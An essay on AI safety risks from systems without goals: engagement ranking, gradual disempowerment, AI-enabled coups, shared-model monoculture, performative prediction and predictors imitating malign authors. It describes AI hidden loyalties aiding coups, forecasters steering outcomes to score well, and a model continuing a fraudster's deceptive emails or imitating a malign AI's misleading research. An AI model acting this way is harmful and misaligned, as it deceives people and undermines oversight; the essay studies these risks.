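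Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a gardening post, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. For a post insulting a politician, the chances are 3%, 1% and 2%. With weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 27 for a reply, and ignoring author replies, the insult ranks higher, with a score of 0.565 to the gardening post's 0.124. If a reply counted the same as a retweet, the same predictions would put the gardening post ahead, 0.072 to 0.045.

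Suppose the company shows each version to a random sample of users and keeps the one that brings people back more often. If arguments bring people back, the company will keep the version that gives replies more weight. The engineer who proposed it, the analyst who measured its effect and the manager who approved it may all dislike arguments, but together they generated options, measured the results and picked the best. The model needed no representation of the target.

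*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an independent, pre-registered audit, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but may also have shown people more opinions they already held.

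*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change detectably.

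Among the other 3,759 people, who had started with the algorithm on, switching it off changed none of the political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Turning off a harmful optimiser may therefore not undo its effects.

The trial does not show that the engagement target alone caused the political shift, since the owner's preferences could also have shaped the feed. However, an earlier study found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. Other evidence on recommenders is mixed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which personalised news rankings that rewarded engagement raised clicks on extreme content by about 20%. *The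 Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports simulations in which recommenders reduced the amount of extreme content seen by users who follow their own tastes, because those users rarely want it. The measured harms are modest, but they come from a real system whose model has no goals.

### What happens when institutions need people less

Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need people to function. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that capable AI could remove this dependence, and that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take control.

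Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies mostly pay people to make things that other people want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens' taxes and have less reason to listen to those citizens.

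If AI did most of the work, every government could become like a rentier state. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that didn't, so even leaders who saw the danger would feel pressure to give AI control. AI would also follow existing bad incentives more effectively, as a better recommender system would if it were still aimed at engagement.

These institutions can check one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also weaken another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. People might end up comfortable but unable to change anything, or unable to afford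 land and energy that AI-run businesses can use more profitably.

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. The paper does not derive this figure, which is his personal judgement.

Most of this argument requires AI to replace labour, and a system that only answers questions would replace some analysts and lawyers but no lorry drivers or soldiers. However, a system can act without searching. A network could drive a lorry out of trained habit, without comparing outcomes. Enough systems like that would make human labour unnecessary, so much of the argument would still hold if AI did not search, though far less would hold if AI could not act.

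Some of the hazard would remain even if AI only gave advice and people took all the actions. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such case, in which politicians still formally decide but ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law says. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a commercial case, in which people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it because they are more efficient, even though their work is out of line with what people alone would value.

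### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, sets out the main objections in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that people with money would still decide which films, news and ideas sell. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose much of their influence, but argues that a small group of people would still hold power.

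He also doubts that the people running a few dominant countries and AI companies would let themselves be sidelined. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. A slow process would also leave time to respond. He guesses that a future in which *everyone* loses power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

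Defenders of the gradual account reply that ownership lasts only as long as a state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone living entirely on dividends can't. They also point out that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he has no real say in how the government spends them. The example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time. An official whose truthful adviser tells him that the remedy is a drastic reform of his own government may ignore the advice.

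*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Governments could interrupt that progress by slowing development, but the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make each of them reluctant to go first.

Davidson makes strong objections to the claim that all humans would lose control, but they give little reassurance about people outside the small group that keeps it. He also tried to make the best case for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that case, dozens of companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks. This would work even if the AI only gave advice, since it requires only that buyers choose the adviser they like best.

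### Taking power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could make such refusals less of an obstacle to a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three developments. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that everybody else trusts. And a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and making sure that no single group controls the strongest capabilities.

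AI systems that only give advice could help coup plotters choose when to act, draft legal justifications and work out from private messages which commanders would object. The plotters would still need people to carry out the plan, because replacing soldiers requires machines that act, though those machines need not search over outcomes.

AI advice would be more useful to an elected leader who weakens courts, election rules and the press one step at a time. The police and civil service already take orders from such a leader, as long as each step looks lawful. The leader mainly needs legal skill and political judgement, which a very good adviser could supply. Opponents with the same adviser could prepare their defence, so the leader's advantage depends heavily on having exclusive access.

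The maker of a predictor without goals can slant its answers by choosing the training data, even though the predictor itself can't be loyal to anyone. LawZero's safety argument for the Scientist AI depends on nobody having done this. If several ministries asked a slanted model which of two generals was more dependable, they would all get the same name, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

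### The same adviser everywhere

An unintentional mistake also affects more decisions when everyone asks the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone fails on the same cases.

Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of misjudging a new kind of loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in ten trillion. If they all follow the same model, and it also has a 5% chance of misjudging the loan, the chance is one in twenty. The expected number of banks that get it wrong is the same in both cases, but an economy can absorb one bank's mistake much more easily than ten at once.

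*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with ten AI agents that ran on one model and forecast 50 yes-or-no questions. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, that is about 1.4. Across model families, the figure ranged from about 1.2 for Mistral models to 1.6 for Llama models. The ten agents trading together were right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents clearly added nothing.

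*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on how we define independence and which models and questions we compare. Good forecasters also agree when a question is easy. A general measure of monoculture is therefore hard to define, though whether several banks bought the same credit model is a matter of fact. Buying from different suppliers should reduce monoculture, but probably less than it seems to, because their models learn from much of the same text.

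### Approving what nobody can check

The standard safeguard is to require a human to approve the advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). Recent experiments found many cases of both.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, and they caught only 39% of the AI's mistakes. Overall, they made the right call about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the advice. More elaborate interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad. Participants in one condition accepted correct advice more often than those in another (77.4% against 67.8%) but caught fewer mistakes (35.4% against 43.8%).

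A human check can therefore be worth having even if it makes decisions worse on average, provided it catches the disastrous mistakes. The experiment does not show whether people are better at catching those.

Expertise gives people a little protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on judgements about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, and lay participants 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

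*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people learned how much to trust an adviser only if they were told the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An adviser arguing for the truth had an advantage only in back-and-forth conversation with people who were already confident of the right answer.

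A trader learns within days whether a forecast was right, but many institutions rarely get such feedback. A loan officer finds out whether the applicants he accepted repaid, but never whether those he rejected would have. A minister may leave office before anyone knows what a law did. Over-reliance on AI advice is therefore likely to be worst where outcomes are slow to appear or can't be observed, which includes much of government.

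Across five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to withhold judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When rewarded for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Officials often have more at stake than the participants did, and their decisions may face appeals and second opinions, so experiments like these may overstate how easily institutions go wrong.

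### Delay, courts and rivals

Even a careless approver slows things down. A program could send a million letters overnight, but an official who must sign each one gives other people time to object, and investigators can later ask why he signed. This protection weakens if an organisation judges staff by how quickly they approve.

Courts have also begun to look at what companies optimise for. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found the two companies liable for products that harmed a young woman who had used them since childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million. The case concerned how the companies designed the apps, since American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating child exploitation laws. According to Law360's *Meta,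 YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed.

These cases show that institutions adapt, but slowly. The woman sued in 2023 over harm that began when she was a child, and she was 20 by the time of the verdict. That delay is tolerable when damage builds up over years and money can partly make up for it. Such slow adaptation would help much less against a leader who had taken control of the courts.

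Rivals can quickly exploit an organisation's mistakes. A bank that keeps rejecting good borrowers should lose them to a bank with better judgement, and a newspaper can build its reputation by exposing a ministry's mistake. But this depends on the rival reaching a different judgement, and a rival that consults the same model will probably reject the same borrowers.

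## Forecasts that bring about what they forecast

A lender that turns away a good borrower never learns that she would have repaid. If it instead charges her a high interest rate because its model rates her as risky, the extra interest may push her into default, and her default will then count as evidence that the model was right. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use a similar simplified example to introduce *Performative Prediction*, and they call a prediction performative when it changes the probability of what it predicts.

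The lender's model has no goal and compares no outcomes. It estimates a probability, the lender sets a price, and the borrower struggles to pay it. Performative effects can also prevent the predicted outcome. If a radio station forecasts a jam on the bridge, drivers take the ring road and the bridge stays clear. A forecast changes nothing unless somebody acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes a little far in holding that such effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. But people are more likely to act on forecasts from a source they trust, so a very good predictor should have more influence than a poor one.

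### Fixed points

Let *p* be the forecast that people see, and *f*(*p*) the true probability of the event after they react to the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*.

Suppose the chance of a jam on the bridge is 90% when the radio station forecasts no risk, and each percentage point added to the forecast keeps enough drivers away to lower the chance by 0.8 points. If the station announces 90%, the true chance falls to 18%. If it announces 50%, the true chance is 50%, so the forecast is right even though drivers reacted to it.

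In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts do exist. For a yes-or-no question, if the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point, because the probability can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0% or above 100% when the forecast is 100%.

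The station still has to find that forecast without knowing how drivers will react. The usual approach is to retrain repeatedly, each time fitting a new model to what happened under the old one and deploying it. On the bridge, a station that starts at 90% would next announce 18%, then 76%, 30% and 66%, approaching 50%. If each point added to the forecast lowered the chance of a jam by 1.2 points instead, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if small changes to the model cause only small changes in people's behaviour and the measure of error is well behaved, and that it can fail if either condition is missing.

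In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removes the condition on people's behaviour and shows that a learner can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they help to cause, often with about as much data and computing as ordinary prediction takes. His method handles sudden jumps in how people respond by choosing at random among several forecasts. Suppose a government sends food whenever the published chance of famine reaches 50%, and famine follows 20% of the time with the food and 80% without it. No single forecast is accurate. A forecaster that picks 49.9% or 50.1% with equal probability is right on average, because famine then follows half the time.

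This forecaster also leaves the region without food half the time. A forecaster that always announced 60% would be badly wrong, because famine would then follow only 20% of the time, but the food would always arrive. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts are always possible but often undesirable.

### A newspaper that forecasts a bank run

Some events have several fixed points, and which one a forecaster reaches can matter a great deal. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true chance of a run is

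*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate when one of the brackets is zero, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Between 10% and 60% the true chance is lower than the forecast, and between 60% and 90% it is higher. The true chances and scores in the table are calculated from this formula, and the paper does not report them.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
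|---|---|---|
| 3% (best-scoring low forecast) | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.623 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% (best-scoring forecast) | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The newspaper's forecast depends on how its forecaster works. A forecaster that ignores its own influence will be wrong. If it learned from banks that no newspaper wrote about, and 30% of those had runs, it forecasts a 30% chance of a run when the true chance is 24.6%. Anyone can find this error by comparing its forecasts with how often runs occur.

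Retraining the forecaster corrects that error. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each new forecast is the share of them that suffered runs after the last one. If it starts at 50%, it next prints 47.6% and then 44.6%. After ten rounds it is below 12%, and it settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it climbs to 88% after ten rounds and settles at 90%. The forecast settles at 10% from any start below 60% and at 90% from any start above it. Near 60%, each round increases the distance from 60% by about a fifth, so the forecast can't stay there. With 100 banks in each round, the share that suffers runs typically differs from the true chance by about five points, so luck can easily move a forecast of 58% above 60% and towards 90%.

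Nobody in this process compares forecasts by their effects or considers whether a bank run would be bad. Yet two newspapers could both end up with perfect forecasting records, one in a region where one bank in ten has a run and the other in a region where nine in ten do.

The third kind of forecaster chooses whatever forecast earns the highest score. Oesterheld and colleagues consider proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most, on average, for reporting its true belief, provided the report can't affect the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, if the true probability is *q*, the expected score on a yes-or-no question is

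1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 2(*p* − *q*)²

The middle term is a penalty for the event's uncertainty, and the last term is a penalty for misreporting it. If *q* is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the last penalty, by being honest. In the bank's case *q* depends on *p*, so the forecaster can also reduce the middle penalty by making the outcome more certain. Compared with an honest forecast of 90%, announcing that a run is certain adds 0.006 to the misreporting penalty and takes 0.078 off the uncertainty penalty. The forecaster therefore announces that a run is certain, and 94.6% of the banks it covers suffer one.

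This forecaster searches over outcomes. For each candidate forecast, it predicts how readers would react and scores the result, then picks the forecast with the best score. A rule against runtime consequentialist search would exclude it, even though its only action is to print a number and its only objective is a good score.

That rule wouldn't stop people from running the same search outside the model. Suppose a newspaper chain tries several simple forecasters in different towns, each of which always prints the same number, and keeps the one with the best record. The one that always prints a 100% chance of a run wins. None of the forecasters searched, and the staff chose among them only by accuracy. Consequence invariance, LawZero's rule that a prediction's effects must not shape the predictor's training, forbids this selection. But it lets developers add outcomes to the data as ordinary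 observations, so it does not by itself prevent the drift to 90%.

### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

The bank example is not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if the effect of forecasts varies smoothly and without special coincidences, the best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point. This is because a small misreport can reduce the penalty for uncertainty by much more than it increases the penalty for misreporting. If the newspaper lowers an honest 10% forecast to 9%, the true chance of a run falls to 9.6%. The penalty for uncertainty drops by about 0.006, while the penalty for misreporting rises by less than 0.0001. Exceptions arise only in unusual cases, such as when a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

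Even when a forecast has little influence on an event, the best-scoring forecast can be far from accurate. Suppose each ten-point change in a forecast moves the true chance by only two points, and the accurate forecast is 87.5%. The best-scoring forecast is then 100%, but the event happens 90% of the time, so the forecast is off by ten points. In 948 simulated problems with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average gap of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. They call their simulations toy models, and the figure is not an estimate for real forecasters.

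For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as the designer likes, as long as there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But as the allowed gap shrinks, the rewards for accuracy have to differ enormously between one probability and another. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. An AI trained this way might become much worse at forecasting events near 50%. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on how the designer sets it up, so it would push the bank's forecaster towards either 90% or 10%.

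For questions with three or more possible answers, in general no proper scoring rule eliminates the error that arises when forecasts influence outcomes. When that influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. Many important questions are of this kind, such as which of three candidates will win an election.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training that treats the outcome as given while it adjusts the forecast, as retraining and some other standard methods do. The forecaster then ends up at or near a fixed point, and which one depends on accidents such as where it started. They think such a system could be safer because it is honest and doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. But the newspaper could still end up at 90% by accident. They suggest using such a forecaster only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point. If a ten-point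 change in the forecast always moves the truth by less than ten points, there is only one fixed point, although it might still be a bad one.

Researchers disagree about whether steering is a fault. Perdomo points out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still explain nothing. If forecasts always make themselves true, a forecast of 50% is calibrated but as uninformative as a coin toss, while forecasts of 0% and 100% are both perfectly accurate. Much of the literature on performative prediction therefore looks for models that perform best under the outcomes they themselves influence, and some of it builds the desired outcome into the measure of success. Oesterheld and colleagues treat any incentive other than honesty as a problem, though they admit this view of safety is simplistic.

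Both sides have a point, because they have different systems in mind. A health department that forecasts heart disease openly wants people to prevent it. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy steers towards whatever outcome is easiest to predict, such as an empty town, even though nobody chose that outcome.

### Hiding the forecaster from itself

Writers on AI safety often discuss this problem through Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019, according to LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*). The story is about the worry that a machine that only minimises its prediction error could come to favour self-fulfilling prophecies.

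An obvious remedy is to build a predictor with no concept of itself, so that it can't reason about the effects of its own answers. In John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*,

 the predictor is of this kind. It knows a great deal about the world but does not know that it is part of it.

A commenter on that post pointed out that the predictor's picture of the world may still include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions. In the bank example, suppose the predictor's data show that a newspaper prints a forecast every week and that runs are common after high forecasts. When asked about the bank, the predictor estimates what the newspaper will print and then what depositors will do. If it expects the newspaper to print 90%, it answers 90%. The newspaper prints that answer and the forecast comes true, without the predictor having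 to work out that it produces the newspaper's forecasts.

To predict that machine exactly, the predictor would have to simulate a system that is trying to simulate the machine, and so on without end. In practice the predictor would probably stop at a rough guess about what the newspaper will print, and that guess would determine whether it forecasts 10% or 90%.

If a predictor does not know that the newspaper will print its answer, it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect, so it should not forecast a bank run with certainty to improve its score. But it can still end up at the bad fixed point, where forecasting a run causes one, and a very capable predictor might work out that the printed forecast is its own.

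### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different remedy in 2017, called a counterfactual oracle. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance that a device erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle receives a score only when this happens. It therefore can't raise its score by steering its readers, and its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

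The drawback is that the answer describes a different situation from the one its readers are in. If jams are 90% likely when nobody hears a forecast, the oracle gives 90%, but the chance falls to 18% once the radio broadcasts that figure. For a warning, though, the chance without a forecast is often the right information. A government deciding whether to send food, for example, wants to know how likely famine is if it does nothing.

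The method is also slow and somewhat wasteful. If the device erases one answer in 100, an oracle that makes one forecast a week gets a score about once every two years, and users lose each answer that is erased. Erasing more answers speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful.

Erasure also covers only one answer at a time. If ten newspapers use the same model and the device erases one forecast, the other nine still reach the public, so the oracle isn't forecasting a world without its influence. And the method removes only the reward for steering, so a system that had acquired other aims could still pursue them through the answers people read.

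### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors often use models that estimate a patient's chance of survival, and such a model can do harm without any of the machinery of scores and rewards. In van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*,

 the hypothetical case is a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat only those who are likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the patients who gain nothing and withholding treatment from those who would benefit.

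The usual check on such a model is whether it ranks patients correctly. Statisticians measure this with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Invented figures show how a model's AUC can rise while more patients die. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model's AUC is 0.60 while the hospital treats everyone. When the hospital follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 100 more of every 1,000 patients die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

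A forecast can also help prevent what it forecasts. Suppose a model identifies the half of patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack, while the rest have a 10% risk. Doctors then give the higher-risk half preventive drugs, which no patients received before, and the drugs halve their risk. Heart attacks fall from 200 to 125 per 1,000 patients, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though its use was preventing heart attacks.

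Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, for example, the event happens to 40% of the people to whom it gives a 40% chance. In the radiotherapy example, the model keeps predicting 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so the loss of calibration shows that something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either the doctors are treating the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only for people to whom it makes no difference. But a loss of calibration doesn't show whether the change was good or bad, since the heart model loses its calibration too.

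Retraining would then hide the harm. In the hospital's new data, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so a retrained model predicts 20%, the hospital goes on withholding treatment, and the prediction stays accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the aim of the field as finding models that work well on the data they produce, a standard the retrained cancer model meets.

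The proofs cover a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no feature. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models with a rising AUC also appear when treatment works about equally well for both groups, so the problem doesn't depend on a reversal like the one with fast-growing tumours. They also note that doctors use a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that treatment would be futile.

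Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend monitoring medical AI after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the guidance centres on predictive performance. They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen care-givers, withholds it from others, and compares how the two groups' patients fare. Where that isn't possible, they suggest smaller clinical studies.

### Measuring the effect in the field

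Field measurements are harder to find than examples. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations, and Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real data with simulated reactions. Measurement is difficult partly because a model usually gives similar people similar forecasts. A lender's records, for example, show how risky borrowers fared at high interest rates but not how the same borrowers would have fared at low ones. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that estimates from the property website Zillow affect house sale prices.

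Perdomo and colleagues mention that a forecast of where crime will happen can lead police to send officers there, which deters it. But officers also record more of the crime that happens near them. Suppose two districts have 100 offences each, and police record 10% of offences under normal patrols and 20% under double patrols. If a model wrongly rates the first district as worse and the police double its patrols, they will record 20 offences there and 10 in the other, so the records will support the forecast.

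*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, cites one of the more thorough field studies. Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues examined an early-warning system in Wisconsin that scores pupils' risk of dropping out so that schools can help them. The system ranked pupils accurately over nearly a decade. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

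If schools act successfully on such a warning, it should become less accurate, because some of the pupils at risk would then graduate. Lasting accuracy is therefore a slightly bad sign in a warning system, though a small benefit could easily go unnoticed. The Wisconsin result also suggests that the danger is limited. Many forecasts have little influence because the people who receive them lack the money or staff to act on them.

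Forecasts seem to have more influence where acting on them is easy or automatic. When X's feed shifted some users' political views, the software acted on the feed's predictions without anyone having to decide to.

### Markets and AI forecasters

A prediction market contract pays out if an event happens, so its price works as a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues model such a market and find that, if every trader is small, prices settle close to a fixed point. The bank example shows why. When a contract that pays $1 if there is a run trades at 70 cents, the true chance of a run is 71.8%, so the contract is slightly cheap. Traders buy it, the rising price frightens more depositors, and the price climbs towards 90 cents. At 50 cents the contract is slightly expensive, and the price falls towards 10 cents. No trader needs to want a run for this to happen, because each is only buying underpriced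 contracts and selling overpriced ones.

A large trader has an incentive to steer the market that a small trader lacks, because its own trades move the price enough to change the outcome. Many small traders who rely on one AI model may together resemble a large one, because they would tend to buy and sell at the same time. If each trader only follows the model's estimate, the group still has no reason to steer the market. But if a developer trains the model to increase its users' combined profits, the training would reward forecasts that move the market in a profitable direction.

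AI forecasters that learn only from already settled questions don't have this incentive, because their forecasts can't change the past. An ordinary proper scoring rule then rewards honesty. However, these forecasters never learn how people react to their forecasts. The resulting error matters little while few people consult them, but it grows with the audience. To correct it, a developer has to train on what happened after people read the forecasts, and the training method then determines whether the model learns to allow for its influence or to exploit it.

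Defenders of goal-free predictors can point out that a newspaper that sees its forecasts causing bank runs can stop printing them, and that a predictor without goals won't try to prevent this. Credit rating agencies and opinion polls have influenced what they measure for decades, and societies have mostly coped. But the newspaper has to notice the effect first, and if its forecasts always come true, it has no reason to look for one. It could find out by running a trial like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals, printing forecasts in some randomly chosen towns and withholding them in others. If nine in ten banks have runs in the first group and one in ten in the second, the forecasts are causing most of the runs. This works for local banks but not for the national economy, because there is only one and a forecast can't be withheld from half of it.

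## Predictors that imitate dangerous agents

A forecast of a bank run does damage because depositors react to it. Predicted text can also do damage if somebody acts on it, and the harm depends partly on whose writing the model was predicting.

Suppose a finance clerk has been stealing from his company for a year, and a model's prompt contains his emails to the auditor. The most likely next email is another lie, one that fits the earlier lies and keeps the auditor away from the bank statements. The model has learned from many emails by people with something to hide, so it can predict and write this one without wanting the money or comparing ways to hide the theft. If a program sends each email and adds the auditor's replies to the prompt, the fraud can continue without the clerk.

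A model that learns from text by all kinds of authors has to learn to write like all of them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains this with the persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues (2026). According to the theory, imitating a person-like character is an effective way to predict the next word, so models learn to infer from the context which character is speaking. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely but leaves the others in place. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports part of this theory. In its experiments, training models on stories about human characters gave the assistant some of those characters' traits, although the stories did not describe the assistant.

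### Who would have written a brilliant document

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask in *Conditioning Predictive Models* whether people could safely get advanced research out of a very good text predictor. Their method relies on the prompt, which the model continues as if it came from a real document. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI do what people intend), it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of how such an article would continue. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to contain a full solution.

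Users can therefore get better work by describing a better document, but doing so changes who probably wrote it. The players in an exceptionally strong chess game were almost certainly human in 1990 and almost certainly machines by 2022. Similarly, if a prompt describes a brilliant research paper from next year, a good predictor may assign a high probability that an AI wrote it. Some of the AIs that might exist by then would be malign, and one of them might publish a flawed solution to mislead readers. The predictor would then output its best guess at that misleading paper.

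Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the training data contained nothing by a malign superintelligence, since the predictor only has to assign some probability to one existing. The predictor also doesn't have to be superhuman. Nobody should trust a human researcher who is doing his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and Hubinger and colleagues say that hundreds of such researchers could pose an existential risk. They don't explain how hundreds of human-level deceivers would succeed, and readers would be more likely to catch human-level deception than superhuman deception. But their argument shows that a predictor can give hostile advice without having hostile aims.

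Using a predictor to produce research is least useful when malign AI is likely, which is also when people most need the research. The predictor may then imitate a malign AI. If malign AI is unlikely, the predictor will probably imitate humans and the research will be safe to read.

### Prompts that make a malign author less likely

One remedy is to write a prompt that describes a world with fewer AI systems. The prompt could set the document in the near future or include news of a disaster that destroyed the chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war after which some safety researchers survive and keep working. But the less time the prompt allows, the less likely people are to have finished the work. An invented future event also can't rule out that a malign AI already exists and is faking the news.

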